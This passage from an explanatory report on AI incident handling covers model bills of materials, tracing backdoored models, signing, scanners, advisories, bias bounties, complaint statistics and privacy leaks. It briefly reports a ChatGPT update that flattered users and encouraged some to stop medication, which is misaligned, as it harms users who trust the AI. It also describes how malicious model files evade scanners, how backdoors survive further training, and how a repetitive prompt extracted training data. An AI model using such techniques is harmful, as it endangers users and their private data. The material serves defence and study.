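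*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argues that the G7's voluntary elements can't serve as a baseline, and that some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. It proposes starting with a shorter set that includes names, versions, identifiers, hashes, licences, suppliers and the models each model derives from. A short list that everyone completes would be more useful for tracing than a long one that most people leave half empty. Many large developers treat their training data as a trade secret, and the list should record that gap too.

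Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured how much of this information public models provide. They ran OWASP's generator, which builds a list from a model's public page, on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator scores each list out of 100:

score = penalty factor × Σ (fields present / fields in category × points for category)

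On average, the basic structure scored 20 out of 20 points, the metadata 8 out of 20, the model's identity 16.4 out of 20, documentation of its data and limitations 5.9 out of 30, and external links 6.8 out of 10. The total was about 57 out of 100, and penalties for missing important fields reduced it to 54.3. The 20 points for basic structure mean little, because the generator supplied it every time.

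Almost all the lists had a description of the model, but only 211 (0.22%) had a meaningful one. Datasets appeared in 39% and an assessment of safety risks in 10%. The tool may have caused some of these gaps, since it found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, even though model cards commonly include one. The researchers also didn't count the base model as a field, so a list could score well and still not help anyone trace a backdoor.

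### Following the links between models

A bill of materials usually describes one product, so to find every product that a compromised model affects, someone has to combine many of these bills into a dependency graph. Each point in the graph is a component, and each link means "includes" or "derives from". The search starts at the compromised model and finds every component that directly includes or derives from it. It then repeats this for each new component, skipping any already visited, until it finds no more. If a link is missing from the graph, the search misses any component that can be reached only through that link.

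Suppose one base model has 40 adapted versions, and companies use each version in 5 products, for a total of 200. If 60% of the versions record their base model and half of the products record their version, the search finds:

200 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 60 products

The other 140 products may contain the same backdoor, but the search can't reach them. This assumes that the gaps are spread evenly. The community could fill in the records for the 16 undocumented versions, the 100 undocumented products, or both:

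| Records added | Number of new records | Products found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 |
| Base model of every version | 16 | 100 |
| Version used in every product | 100 | 120 |
| Both | 116 | 200 |

Each new version record reveals 2.5 more products on average, while each new product record reveals only 0.6, because 40 of the 100 products use a version whose own base model is unknown. Even if someone could pick out the 60 products with documented versions, each product record would reveal just one product. Starting with version records therefore reveals more products for the same work, unless each one takes more than 2.5 times as much work as a product record.

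Version records are probably also easier to collect than product records. The adapted versions are often on a public hub, which could require every uploader to name the base model or state that there isn't one. Product records are spread across many companies, some of which would rather not reveal which model they use. But with version records alone, the search can find at most 100 products. Once every version is documented, each additional product record reveals one more.

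Longer chains are harder to trace. If each link has a 60% chance of being on record, independently of the others, the chance of tracing a chain of three links is 0.6³, or about 22%. For eight links, it is less than 2%.

A fault in one model could spread to many others. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) mapped 109,211 models and found that 161 base models had given rise to 98,436 others, about 90% of the total. Most chains were only one or two generations long, but the longest was 40. Good records for a few hundred popular models and their direct descendants would therefore cover much of the hub.

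### How many models state their origin

Naming the base model is optional on Hugging Face. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. The share naming a base must be higher among adapted models, because the total includes originals that have no base to name. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that more than 60% of the hub's models have no documented parentage, and adds that nobody verifies what uploaders enter.

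Software can recover some missing links. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that searched the text of model cards for model names, with the base-model field removed. It found the right base model in 54.3% of 2,055 cases. If it did equally well on the 16 undocumented versions in the example, it would identify about 9 of them and reveal some 22 more products. The gain would probably be smaller, since people who skip the field may also write less in the rest of the card.

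Other links are recorded only in places that a hub search wouldn't cover. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) reconstructed the origins of seven models from several kinds of source. One, Olmo 3 Instruct, had 409 upstream components, some of them eight steps away. Across all seven models, 30.5% of the links appeared only in PDFs and technical reports, and 23.5% only in training code. A search limited to Hugging Face pages would have missed at least 54% of the links.

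When nobody recorded which base model a model was built from, researchers can compare the models' weights. *modelDNA* cites at least ten papers showing that traces of a base model can survive further training, merging with another model or rounding of the weights. Outsiders can also use this comparison to check an uploader's claim about a model's origin, but they need access to the weights, which commercial products rarely provide. According to *modelDNA*, the worst error is a false accusation, so whoever finds a match should ask the vendor about it before anyone publishes a warning about its product.

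### Checking who published a model

Next, the vendor has to check which file it has. A program calculates a hash from the file's contents, so changing even one number in the model changes the hash. If the hash of the vendor's original download matches the one in the warning, the vendor has the compromised file. If not, it may still have a version that somebody made by rounding the compromised model's numbers or training it further. A list of bad hashes therefore can't replace a record of what each model derives from.

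Model signing connects the hashes to a publisher. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that develops security guidance, describes how it works. The publisher hashes each file in the model and signs the list of hashes. The user checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list. A match proves that the files are the ones the publisher signed.

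Someone who steals a long-lived signing key can sign malicious files with it. Sigstore, an open-source project, reduces this danger with certificates that expire quickly and are tied to the signer's online identity. Users specify which identity and login provider they expect when they check a model, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, because a valid signature from an unknown account is no reason to trust the file.

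Publishers can also sign provenance records, which describe the data and process that produced a model, or the results of its tests. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim may still be wrong. Applied to the attacks described earlier, signing would have had mixed results:

| Attack | Would checking a signature help? |
|---|---|
| Someone registers an abandoned account name and uploads a different model | Yes, if the original author signed and the user expects that author's identity |
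| A stranger uploads a copy of an OpenAI tool with malware | Yes, if OpenAI signs its tools and the user checks for OpenAI's identity |
| A publisher adds malicious instructions to its own models | No, because the publisher can sign the new files too |
| An intruder takes over a project's release system | Often not, because the intruder may be able to sign as the project |
| A developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data | No, because the developer signs the poisoned model in good faith |

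The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, maintains the main software for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a library and a command-line program that work with any model format. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, but this doesn't show how common signatures are on Hugging Face.

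Experience with other software suggests how to get more models signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included Hugging Face, found that requiring signatures increased their number and that dedicated tools improved their quality. Maintainers who began signing tended to continue, so the hard part was getting them to start. OpenSSF has worked with Google's model hub Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload, so model authors don't have to do anything new.

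Automatic signing would quickly increase the number of signatures, but each one might prove less. Ruoti (2026) reports that among 16.1 million code changes on GitHub, most of the signed ones had a signature that the platform added automatically. Such a signature can show that a file came through a particular account, but an attacker who took over the account would get one too.

Signatures also help only if someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that companies still have to manually set up signature checks for the models their servers download. A tool from the Sigstore project adds a verification step before a labelled service starts. The vendor could use it to keep unsigned or altered models out of the hiring assistant, if it had signed its own adapted version.

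### Scanning shared model files

Bills of materials and signatures help most after someone has identified a bad component, while scanners look for malicious code that nobody has reported yet. Most scanners search a model file, without running it, for instructions on a list of dangerous ones. Attackers can evade them by using an equivalent instruction that isn't on the list, or by packing the file in a way the scanner can't open.

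*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a scanner that runs each model in a separate process and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a network connection. The scanner then compares these requests with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One, which gave an outsider control of the user's computer, had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times.

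Ali and Case then tested how many of the 41 other scanners would catch:

| Scanner | Malicious models detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 71% |
| PickleScan, one of those Hugging Face uses | 56% | 44% |
| Fickling | 80% | 20% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | 7% |

The 41 models are the ones ModelShield detected, so these figures don't measure its miss rate. On an older test set, it raised no false alarms but missed files whose harmful code stayed inactive during the scan. An attacker could exploit this by writing code that waits for a particular input. ModelShield is also slower than scanners that only read files, taking a median of 12.3 seconds per model, though Ali and Case consider that fast enough for a hub.

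Hugging Face combines several scanners and displays the most severe result, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). In that paper's tests, PickleScan detected none of the researchers' own attacks, but another scanner flagged at least one of them. Combining scanners means fewer missed attacks, but it also keeps every scanner's false alarms.

False alarms are a serious problem because malicious models are rare. The 41 malicious models were found among 105,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 2,600. A scanner that caught all 41 but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless models would raise about 1,050 false alarms, so 96% of its warnings would be wrong. Tests on small collections can hide this problem. In the benchmark for *DITTO* (2026), another scanner, 92 of the 1,051 models are malicious, or about 1 in 11. A scanner that caught all 92 with the same 1% error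 rate would raise only about 10 false alarms.

A company can also restrict what a model file may do. *PickleBall* (2025) identifies which functions a model's library needs for loading and blocks all others. It stopped every malicious model in its tests, whereas ModelScan missed 9. But Ali and Case report that PickleBall also failed to load 20% of the harmless models. The Safetensors format avoids most of these problems because it stores weights without executable code, so the vendor could refuse any model in the riskier Pickle format.

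These methods search for code that attacks the computer. None of them would detect the backdoor in the hiring assistant's model, so the vendor still needs the developer's warning.

### Sending warnings that software can read

Machine-readable advisories let software at each company pick up the developer's warning and search for the model. If the developer published the warning only as a web page, somebody at each company would have to notice it and search by hand. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a format for a complete advisory, including the affected versions and the remedy. Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a shorter statement of whether a product is affected, unaffected, fixed or still under investigation.

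For the backdoor, the process could work like this:

1. The model developer publishes an advisory with the model's name, version and hash, and recommends a replacement.
2. The vendor's software compares the advisory with its bills of materials and finds a match in release 4.2 of the hiring assistant.
3. The vendor marks release 4.2 as "under investigation" and tells the employers to stop relying on its scores.
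4. Tests show that the backdoor survived the vendor's further training, so the vendor changes the status to "affected" and blocks the model in its own systems.
5. The vendor adapts and tests a clean model, then publishes release 4.3 as "fixed".

The investigation in step 3 is necessary because a match in the dependency graph doesn't prove that the product is dangerous. Further training may have removed the backdoor, or another vendor may have installed the model without ever switching it on. CISA points out that a "not affected" statement can save users unnecessary work. But the statement proves only that the issuer reached that conclusion. Vendors have an interest in clearing their own products, so they should publish the test behind the decision when they do.

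Advisories also depend on shared names. Friedman and Leiserson warn that model names aren't always unique and that people shorten them or use them inconsistently, so an advisory should also include the hub's identifier for the model and the model file's hash. Even then, it will reach only companies that keep lists of the components they use and have software that compares those lists with advisories. An employer that uses the hiring assistant through a website has no model file to check and may not know when the vendor changes the model. It depends on the vendor to warn it, and its contract should require the vendor to do so.

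### Who maintains the tools

Most of this work happens in open projects, where anyone can inspect the software and suggest changes. Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) acknowledges that modified versions of open models can be hard to trace, and presents shared tools and standards as the remedy. The main contributors are at different stages:

| Contributor | What it provides | Recent activity |
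|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF | Model-signing software and its specification | The Linux Foundation described its security work as ongoing in July 2026 |
| OWASP | CycloneDX and a generator for AI bills of materials | Two separate projects on AI bills of materials were under way in June 2026 |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Guidance on signing and supply-chain security | By June 2026 it was also working on the security of agents and their tools |
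| Hugging Face | Scanning of uploaded models and removal of malicious ones | It removed five malicious repositories in late November 2026 |
| AI Risk Database | A public tool for finding vulnerabilities in public models | MITRE described it as a current project in November 2023; its present status is unclear |

In 2023, MITRE was developing the AI Risk Database with industry and academic partners as an open-source tool that users could search for a model's known weaknesses. A company could consult it before downloading a model or after a warning. But an old entry is of little use if the model has changed since, so users should check when it was last updated. A lack of reported problems may only mean that nobody has examined the model recently.

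### Are the lists only paperwork?

The study by Erfan and colleagues gives some support to the view that AI bills of materials are just compliance paperwork. In that study, one field was filled in 99.99% of the time and meaningful 0.22% of the time, as one would expect if people, or their software, were filling in forms for the sake of it. Friedman and Leiserson share part of this worry, warning that requirements without an agreed minimum could make companies spend money collecting data that does little to manage risk.

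They propose requiring suppliers to use the list, for example to respond to a new vulnerability or to tell a customer whether a product contains a certain component. They know of more than one major contractor that says it already keeps AI bills of materials internally, possibly because it expects the US government to require them. CISA says that bills of materials for software in general significantly speed up responses to new vulnerabilities, but it provides no measurements and does not make this claim about AI bills of materials.

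Two cases described earlier offer some indirect evidence. Exact version numbers protected users of LiteLLM's official package, and Google checks daily for models whose authors have disappeared. In both cases, a record of components and their sources protected users because software acted on it. Neither record was a full AI bill of materials, so these cases support recording exact versions and sources more than they support filling in all 50 of the G7's elements.

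Buyers can test whether a supplier's component list works. An employer could name a model or library without notice and time how long the vendor of its hiring assistant takes to say which releases, if any, contain it. A vendor that needs a week to answer would also need a week after a real warning, even if its list looks complete.

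## Reporting unfair treatment by AI systems

A hiring assistant can score older applicants lower than they deserve even if nobody has tampered with it and every file is exactly what its publisher signed, so a bill of materials or a malware scanner won't reveal the problem. MITRE's exchange accepts reports of such problems under the heading of equitability, but most procedures for handling AI reports come from security and are poorly suited to unfair treatment.

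Security staff look for an attacker and a way in, but a report of unfair treatment may involve neither. They also expect to reproduce the failure by repeating the reporter's steps. A rejected job applicant has only one CV and one low score, which could reflect bias, an ordinary mistake or a fair judgement. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) points out that in both law and common usage, fairness depends on how groups fare. People therefore often can't tell whether a system wronged them until they can compare their experience with others'. Lawsuits over discriminatory algorithms, such as one about hiring software from the company Workday, often begin with one person's experience but take the form of class actions.

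### Two measures that disagree

People also disagree about what fairness requires. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes some measures that compare how often each group gets a good outcome and others that compare how often the system makes mistakes about each group. A system can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a warehouse job that requires a forklift licence. The hiring assistant shortlists 80% of the applicants who have the licence and none of the others.

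| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 800 | 200 |
| Have the licence | 400 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| Shortlisted | 320 (40% of those who applied) | 48 (24% of those who applied) |
| Have the licence but missed the shortlist | 80 (20% of licence holders) | 12 (20% of licence holders) |

The assistant makes mistakes about the same share of licence holders in both groups. But the disparate impact, which is the ratio of positive outcomes, is 24/40 = 0.6, so an older applicant is 60% as likely as a younger one to reach the shortlist.

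The vendor could equalise the outcomes by shortlisting 40% of the older applicants, which is 80 people, at least 20 of whom have no licence. It could instead shortlist only 24% of the younger applicants, but that would turn away 52% of the younger licence holders and still only 20% of the older ones. If the assistant recognises licence holders equally well in both groups, the two measures agree only when both groups hold licences at the same rate.

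Neither measure can show whether the job needs the licence, or why fewer older applicants have one. A fairness report should still name the measure it uses. Otherwise the vendor can answer an accurate complaint about outcomes with equally accurate figures about errors.

### Bounties for finding bias

Some organisations have paid outsiders to look for unfair behaviour in AI systems, as software companies do for security vulnerabilities. Twitter ran the first of these bias bounties in 2021, after a user complained about its automatic photo cropping. Colin Madland, a white PhD student, had posted that the tool favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) recounts how other users then tested it on people of different races, genders and ages. Twitter's analysis confirmed that the tool did not treat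 everyone fairly, and in May 2021 the company began showing photos uncropped.

The bounty followed in August, when participants got access to the cropping model and had one week to find harms that Twitter had not already published. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the winning entry showed that the model preferred faces that were slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned. Other participants found that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in a group photo and favoured English over Arabic script in memes.

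Twitter was already withdrawing the tool, so the bounty didn't cause that, but the company did adopt the contest's scoring rubric for its internal risk assessments. It also concluded that the model had often learned these biases from its training data, a public dataset of where people look in pictures. Other companies use the same data, so the biases are also a supply-chain risk.

The contest had limits. AlgorithmWatch objected in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that Twitter had opened up a relatively unimportant algorithm but not the ones that choose posts and advertisements. Five winners shared $7,000, and about 25 other participants got nothing. The rubric also gave more points for harms that affected more people, which discouraged participants from looking for harms to small groups.

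*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found only five bounty programmes up to November 2024, all run by American organisations. The US Defense Department offered $24,000 to members of the public who could find bias in a language model through an ordinary chat window. The winner showed that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit whose head had led the team behind Twitter's bounty, ran contests in 2024 on harmful chatbot answers, extremist images and the choice of tree-planting sites in India.

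The survey records no product that a developer fixed because of these later programmes, and Twitter was the only company that had opened its own tool to a bias bounty. Humane Intelligence's contests mostly asked people to improve a dataset or build a model, so often no developer was waiting for the results. Its autumn 2026 contest, on gaps in public map data in places exposed to climate risk, has a similar design. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026) explains that every entry receives a bias scorecard but only accuracy affects the ranking. The top accuracy prize is $4,500, and the prize for the best discovery of bias is $500.

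IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, instead recruited people for their knowledge of a culture. Its *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes how 54 experts from nine Asian countries helped choose which stereotypes to test for, then tried to elicit them from four language models in English and regional languages. They produced more than 1,000 successful prompts. Campaign Asia reports that 86.1% of the bias incidents in the whole exercise, which included over 300 people online, took only one prompt. Successes therefore usually took little effort, but the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users see such answers, because the participants were trying to provoke them.

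### What the public registries miss

Public registries, which rely heavily on news reports, contain some fairness cases. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) found several in the AI Incident Database, including Workday's hiring software and a Michigan system for detecting unemployment fraud. Much unfair treatment never reaches a registry. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists five necessary steps: somebody detects the harm, recognises AI as the cause, records it and reports it, and the registry picks up the report. If each step succeeded half the time, independently of the others, only about 3% of cases would reach the registry.

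The framework's example is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody affected can afford to pursue a claim, and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found a similar gap in 1,331 incidents involving children, taken from three registries that draw mainly on English-language sources. Journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms had described every incident, and no record contained a child's own account.

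### Pooling individual complaints

Complaints about an AI system, taken together, can reveal a pattern that no single complaint proves. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* for permanent reporting channels, with an organiser who combines reports over time and acts on the findings. They knew of no such channel in mainstream public use for AI, but they describe several closely related ones.

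| Who reported | What the reports showed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube viewers, through a browser extension from the non-profit Mozilla | Recommendations led people to videos they regretted watching, and non-English speakers fared worst | YouTube responded in public but never disclosed a change |
| Ride-hailing drivers, through a tool called FairFare | How much drivers earned, and how far companies underpaid them | Drivers organised, and the figures influenced legislation |
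| Customers of US banks and lenders, through a federal complaints database | Academics found troubling trends | Firms had to answer each complaint; no known enforcement followed from the trends |
| ChatGPT users, on social media in April 2025 | An update flattered users and encouraged some to stop taking medication | OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week |

ChatGPT is the only case here in which a developer is known to have changed its product. The circumstances were unusually favourable because the fault affected nearly everyone and the examples were funny or alarming enough to spread. Applicants whom a hiring assistant underrates can't see one another's scores, and a post about a low score is unlikely to spread.

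An organisation that buys an AI system can also pool reports about it. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed feedback from staff at a large US hospital system about software that writes up medical appointments. They found signs of risky errors, especially about medication and treatment. A hospital can't repair the software, but it can press the supplier to fix it and tell staff what to check. The 200 employers that use the hiring assistant could do the same if they combined their complaints.

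### A statistical test for harmed groups

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* proposes a test for whether a pool of complaints indicates that a group is being harmed. The organiser compares the group's share of complaints, *c*, with its share of everyone the system has dealt with, *s*, and checks whether *c* is greater than β*s*, where β is a factor the organiser chooses. With β = 1, any over-representation of the group among complaints meets the test.

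A group may be over-represented because its members complain more readily. The researchers handle this with a limit, *b*, on how far the group's number of complaints per case of real harm can exceed the average. It follows from Bayes' rule that:

*c*/*s* = relative risk × (group's complaints per case of harm / average complaints per case of harm)

relative risk ≥ β/*b*

If a group's share of complaints is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, and *b* is 1.25, the group's members suffer harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average person. The complaints alone aren't enough to determine *b*, so somebody has to estimate it from other evidence or assume a value.

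Complaints arrive one by one, and an organiser who checks after each of them has many chances to mistake a random run for a pattern. The simplest version of the test therefore flags a group only when its number of complaints reaches:

threshold = *n*β*s* + √[β*s*(1 − β*s*)] × √(2.07*n* × ln[*k*(2 + log₂ *n*)²/α])

Here *n* is the number of complaints so far, *k* is the number of groups the organiser is watching, and α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. This version is only approximately valid. The version that performed best overall works like a gambler who bets, with each complaint, that the group is over-represented. The test flags the group if the gambler ever multiplies the original stake by *k*/α. This is unlikely to happen if the group isn't over-represented, because the bets are then fair at best.

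Dai and colleagues first tried the method on real reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β = 2 and α = 10%, the betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. The researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for, although doctors' case reports could have suggested it at the time.

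The second experiment used 2019 applications to three large US mortgage lenders. Applicants counted as harmed if a lender refused them despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaints existed, so the researchers ran three simulations, drawing complaints from all rejected applicants, mostly from those with healthy finances, or mostly from those with poor finances. With 115 groups and β = 1.2, the betting version needed an average of 403 to 638 complaints. The groups it flagged first had actually suffered harm about 1.65 to 1.7 times as often as average.

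The simpler version was faster but more likely to give misleading results. When people with poor finances complained most and β was 1.6, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The test had correctly detected excess complaints, but those groups had suffered hardly any extra harm. The vaccine experiment is better evidence that the method works in practice, because nobody knows whether real mortgage applicants would complain in any of the simulated ways.

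### Thirty-five complaints out of a hundred

Suppose people over 50 make up 20% of the hiring assistant's applicants but send 35 of the first 100 complaints. If complaints came equally from everyone, the expected number would be 20:

standard error = √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4

(35 − 20)/4 = 3.75 standard errors above expectation

Chance alone would produce 35 or more about once in 3,000 times. This probability applies to an organiser who chose this group in advance and looked only once. For an organiser who checks after every complaint, with β = 1 and α = 10%, the threshold above is 34.8, which 35 barely exceeds. If the organiser were watching ten groups, the threshold would be 37.2 and the test would not yet flag any of them.

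Even a surplus too large for chance may have nothing to do with the assistant. A trade union might have told its older members about the complaint form. If people over 50 complain at twice the rate of others for such a reason, their expected share is:

(0.2 × 2)/(0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.33

About 33 of the 100 complaints would then come from this group anyway, and 35 would be unremarkable. More complaints of the same kind would only measure the surplus more precisely. Separating the explanations takes other data:

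| Further data | If the assistant is unfair | If older people complain more readily |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist rates for equally qualified applicants | Lower for older people | Similar |
| The same CVs with only the dates changed, to suggest another age | Scores fall as the apparent age rises | Scores stay the same |
| Complaints about jobs for which people read every CV | About 20% from older people | About 33% from older people |
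| Expert review of a random sample of rejections, with or without a complaint | More wrong rejections among older people | Similar error rates |

Both explanations could be partly true. The organiser should also check the 20%, because the vendor may not record ages and the complaints may come mainly from employers that attract older applicants. The vendor and the employers hold most of this data, so a surplus of complaints is a good reason to ask them for it, but not enough to accuse them of discrimination.

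### One forum or two

Security and fairness reports could go to the same forum, because one component can cause both kinds of problem. Suppose a hiring assistant reads PDF files with a library that drops text from certain layouts. An attacker might use this flaw to hide words from the assistant, while applicants whose accessibility software produces such layouts lose credit for much of their work experience. Fixing the library would solve both problems, but if the reports went to separate forums that didn't share information, people in each might dismiss theirs as an oddity.

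IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how the exercise moved from testing for stereotypes to testing for data leaks, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. IMDA tested for the two problems in separate editions, so the challenge is better evidence that one organiser can handle both than that reports of both can share a queue.

Separate forums for fairness and security reports could each have the right experts and rules. Fairness reports need statisticians, discrimination lawyers and people who know the group concerned, while an engineer can often confirm a vulnerability alone. Keeping a vulnerability private for 90 days denies attackers useful information. Attackers could do little with the news that an assistant underrates older job applicants, but keeping it private would leave those applicants losing jobs without knowing that they had grounds to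 object.

The purpose of reporting may also differ. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine safety-critical American industries and concluded that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. Companies share less with a body that can punish them, but a rejected applicant may want a body with that power. Wei and Heim suggest separate channels for different kinds of reporter, with information shared between the channels. US aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for pilots, technicians, air traffic controllers and others.

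It would probably be best to have two forums that share an index of products, releases and underlying models. Each forum would have its own staff and publication rules, and staff at either could search for reports about the same component. Neither forum should turn people away for choosing the wrong one.

### People who can't or don't report

Bias bounties are open to the public, but technical people mostly win them. Kucenko and colleagues found that winners usually had quantitative backgrounds. The Defense Department's contest required no coding, yet a security professional won first prize. In Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination?*, the researcher David Barnard-Wills warns that "the language of hacking" may put off the communities that suffer discrimination. Humane Intelligence offered easier levels and, in one contest, a prize for essays. These changes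 help, but someone who loses a job opportunity because an AI system treated them unfairly should be able to report it without entering a competition.

Pooled complaints ask less of each person, but they miss people who stay silent. Suppose the assistant wrongly rejected people over 50 at twice the rate of others, but they were half as likely to complain about it, perhaps because the form was only in English. If all complaints came from people it had wrongly rejected, their share would be:

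(0.2 × 2 × 0.5)/(0.2 × 2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.2

That is exactly their share of applicants, so the test would find nothing wrong.

Employers could encourage complaints by stating in every rejection message that software scored the application, and by including a link and a telephone number for complaints in the languages their applicants use. The complaint form should ask only for the job, the date and what seemed wrong. Unions, advice centres and relatives should be able to complain on someone's behalf. Some people will still not complain because they fear exposure. Kucenko and colleagues report that queer participants at a workshop worried that taking part in a bias bounty could out them. A forum therefore also has to protect the information complainants provide.

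Small groups need direct tests of the AI system as well as a better form, because the statistical test will tend to detect the larger of two equally harmed groups first. If blind applicants made up 1% of the total and sent twice their share of complaints, they would account for 2 of the first 100 complaints instead of 1. A forum that waited for convincing statistical evidence could wait for years. It would learn much sooner by taking a few hundred CVs, producing a second copy of each with the software that blind applicants use, and comparing the scores of the two versions.

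## Privacy failures, and privacy within reports

AI systems can reveal personal data, and so can reports about them. Communities that share incident reports have to learn from privacy failures without causing new ones, which is difficult because the records that best explain a failure often contain the most private information.

### Data exposed by the surrounding software

Many privacy failures in AI products have little to do with the model. McHire, a recruitment platform that most McDonald's franchisees use, has a chatbot that collects job applicants' details and gives them a personality test. In 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found that a login page for staff at Paradox.ai, which makes McHire, accepted "123456" as both username and password. Once inside, they could open any applicant's record by changing a number, because the server didn't check whether they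 had permission.

According to the researchers' account on ian.sh, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, they could not find a public address for reporting vulnerabilities, so they e-mailed people more or less at random. They disclosed the problem to Paradox and McDonald's at 5:46 p.m. on 30 June. The password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox confirmed the fix the following evening.

The researchers wrote that they could have retrieved the data of more than 64 million applicants, while Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) reported that the information of only five candidates had been viewed. Both could be right, since records can be exposed without anyone viewing them. The larger figure seems to come from the record number of the researchers' own test application, so it may count applications rather than people. Krebs on Security (2025) questioned Paradox's assurance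 that the lapse was isolated, citing other recent breaches that involved the company's employees in Vietnam.

Other exposures took longer to fix:

| Product | What an outsider could read | Reported or found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McHire | Applicants' details and chats | 30 June 2025 | 1 July 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Private chats of a user who opened a malicious shared link | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
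| Meta AI | Other users' prompts and the answers | 26 December 2024 | 24 January 2025 |
| 302.ai, which offers many companies' models through one account | More than 144,000 chat logs | Early August 2026 | About a month later |

The ChatGPT flaw came from the supply chain. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* explains that ChatGPT loaded an outside library with a mathematical keyboard, which accepted commands without properly checking them. The researchers tested the attack only on their own accounts. Meta's flaw was the same kind of missing permission check as McHire's. Bouman's *Meta AI was leaking chatbot prompts and answers to unauthorized users* (2025) reports that the public learned of Meta's flaw in July 2025, almost six months after it was fixed. 302.ai closed its open storage without replying to the people who had found it.

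People sometimes disagree about whether an exposure is a flaw. In July 2026, Reddit users found more than 200 conversations with Claude in search engines. The people who had these conversations had used a "share" button described as giving access to "anyone with the link". According to International Business Times Australia's *Hundreds of Shared Claude AI Conversations Found Publicly Searchable Online*, Anthropic responded that sharing a chat makes it public. Some of the chats contained CVs with names and contact details, and many people had saved copies before the search results disappeared. The case counts as a flaw under the broad definition if the button's wording implied more privacy than users got.

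### Data repeated by the model

A model can also reveal personal data that it learned in training. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the model retains a piece of its training data, from extraction, where someone gets the model to reproduce that piece nearly word for word. Memorised data does no harm until someone extracts it, but the developer may not know it is there.

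*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes the best-documented case, in which a repetitive request made ChatGPT stop responding in its usual conversational style. Most of the output was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied directly from the training data. The researchers told OpenAI at the end of August 2023 and published 90 days later. It is hard to say how long a fix for this kind of failure takes, because a developer can block one request quickly while the data stays in the model.

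Later training can make memorised personal data easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) trained three models to answer harmless factual questions. The models then leaked more of the e-mail addresses they had memorised long before, although the new training contained no personal data. Their reasoning ability and their tendency to refuse harmful requests hardly changed, so the usual pre-release tests would have missed the problem. The experiment covered only e-mail addresses from one American company, Enron, but it gives developers a good reason to repeat a privacy test after each round of training.

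Before a developer fixes such a leak, somebody has to confirm that the data is real. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gave an older open model an empty e-mail header 5,000 times and obtained an average of 374 different addresses that appeared in its training data. The researchers had to match addresses to the training data because models also produce convincing ones that don't exist. A member of the public can't check a commercial model's output this way.

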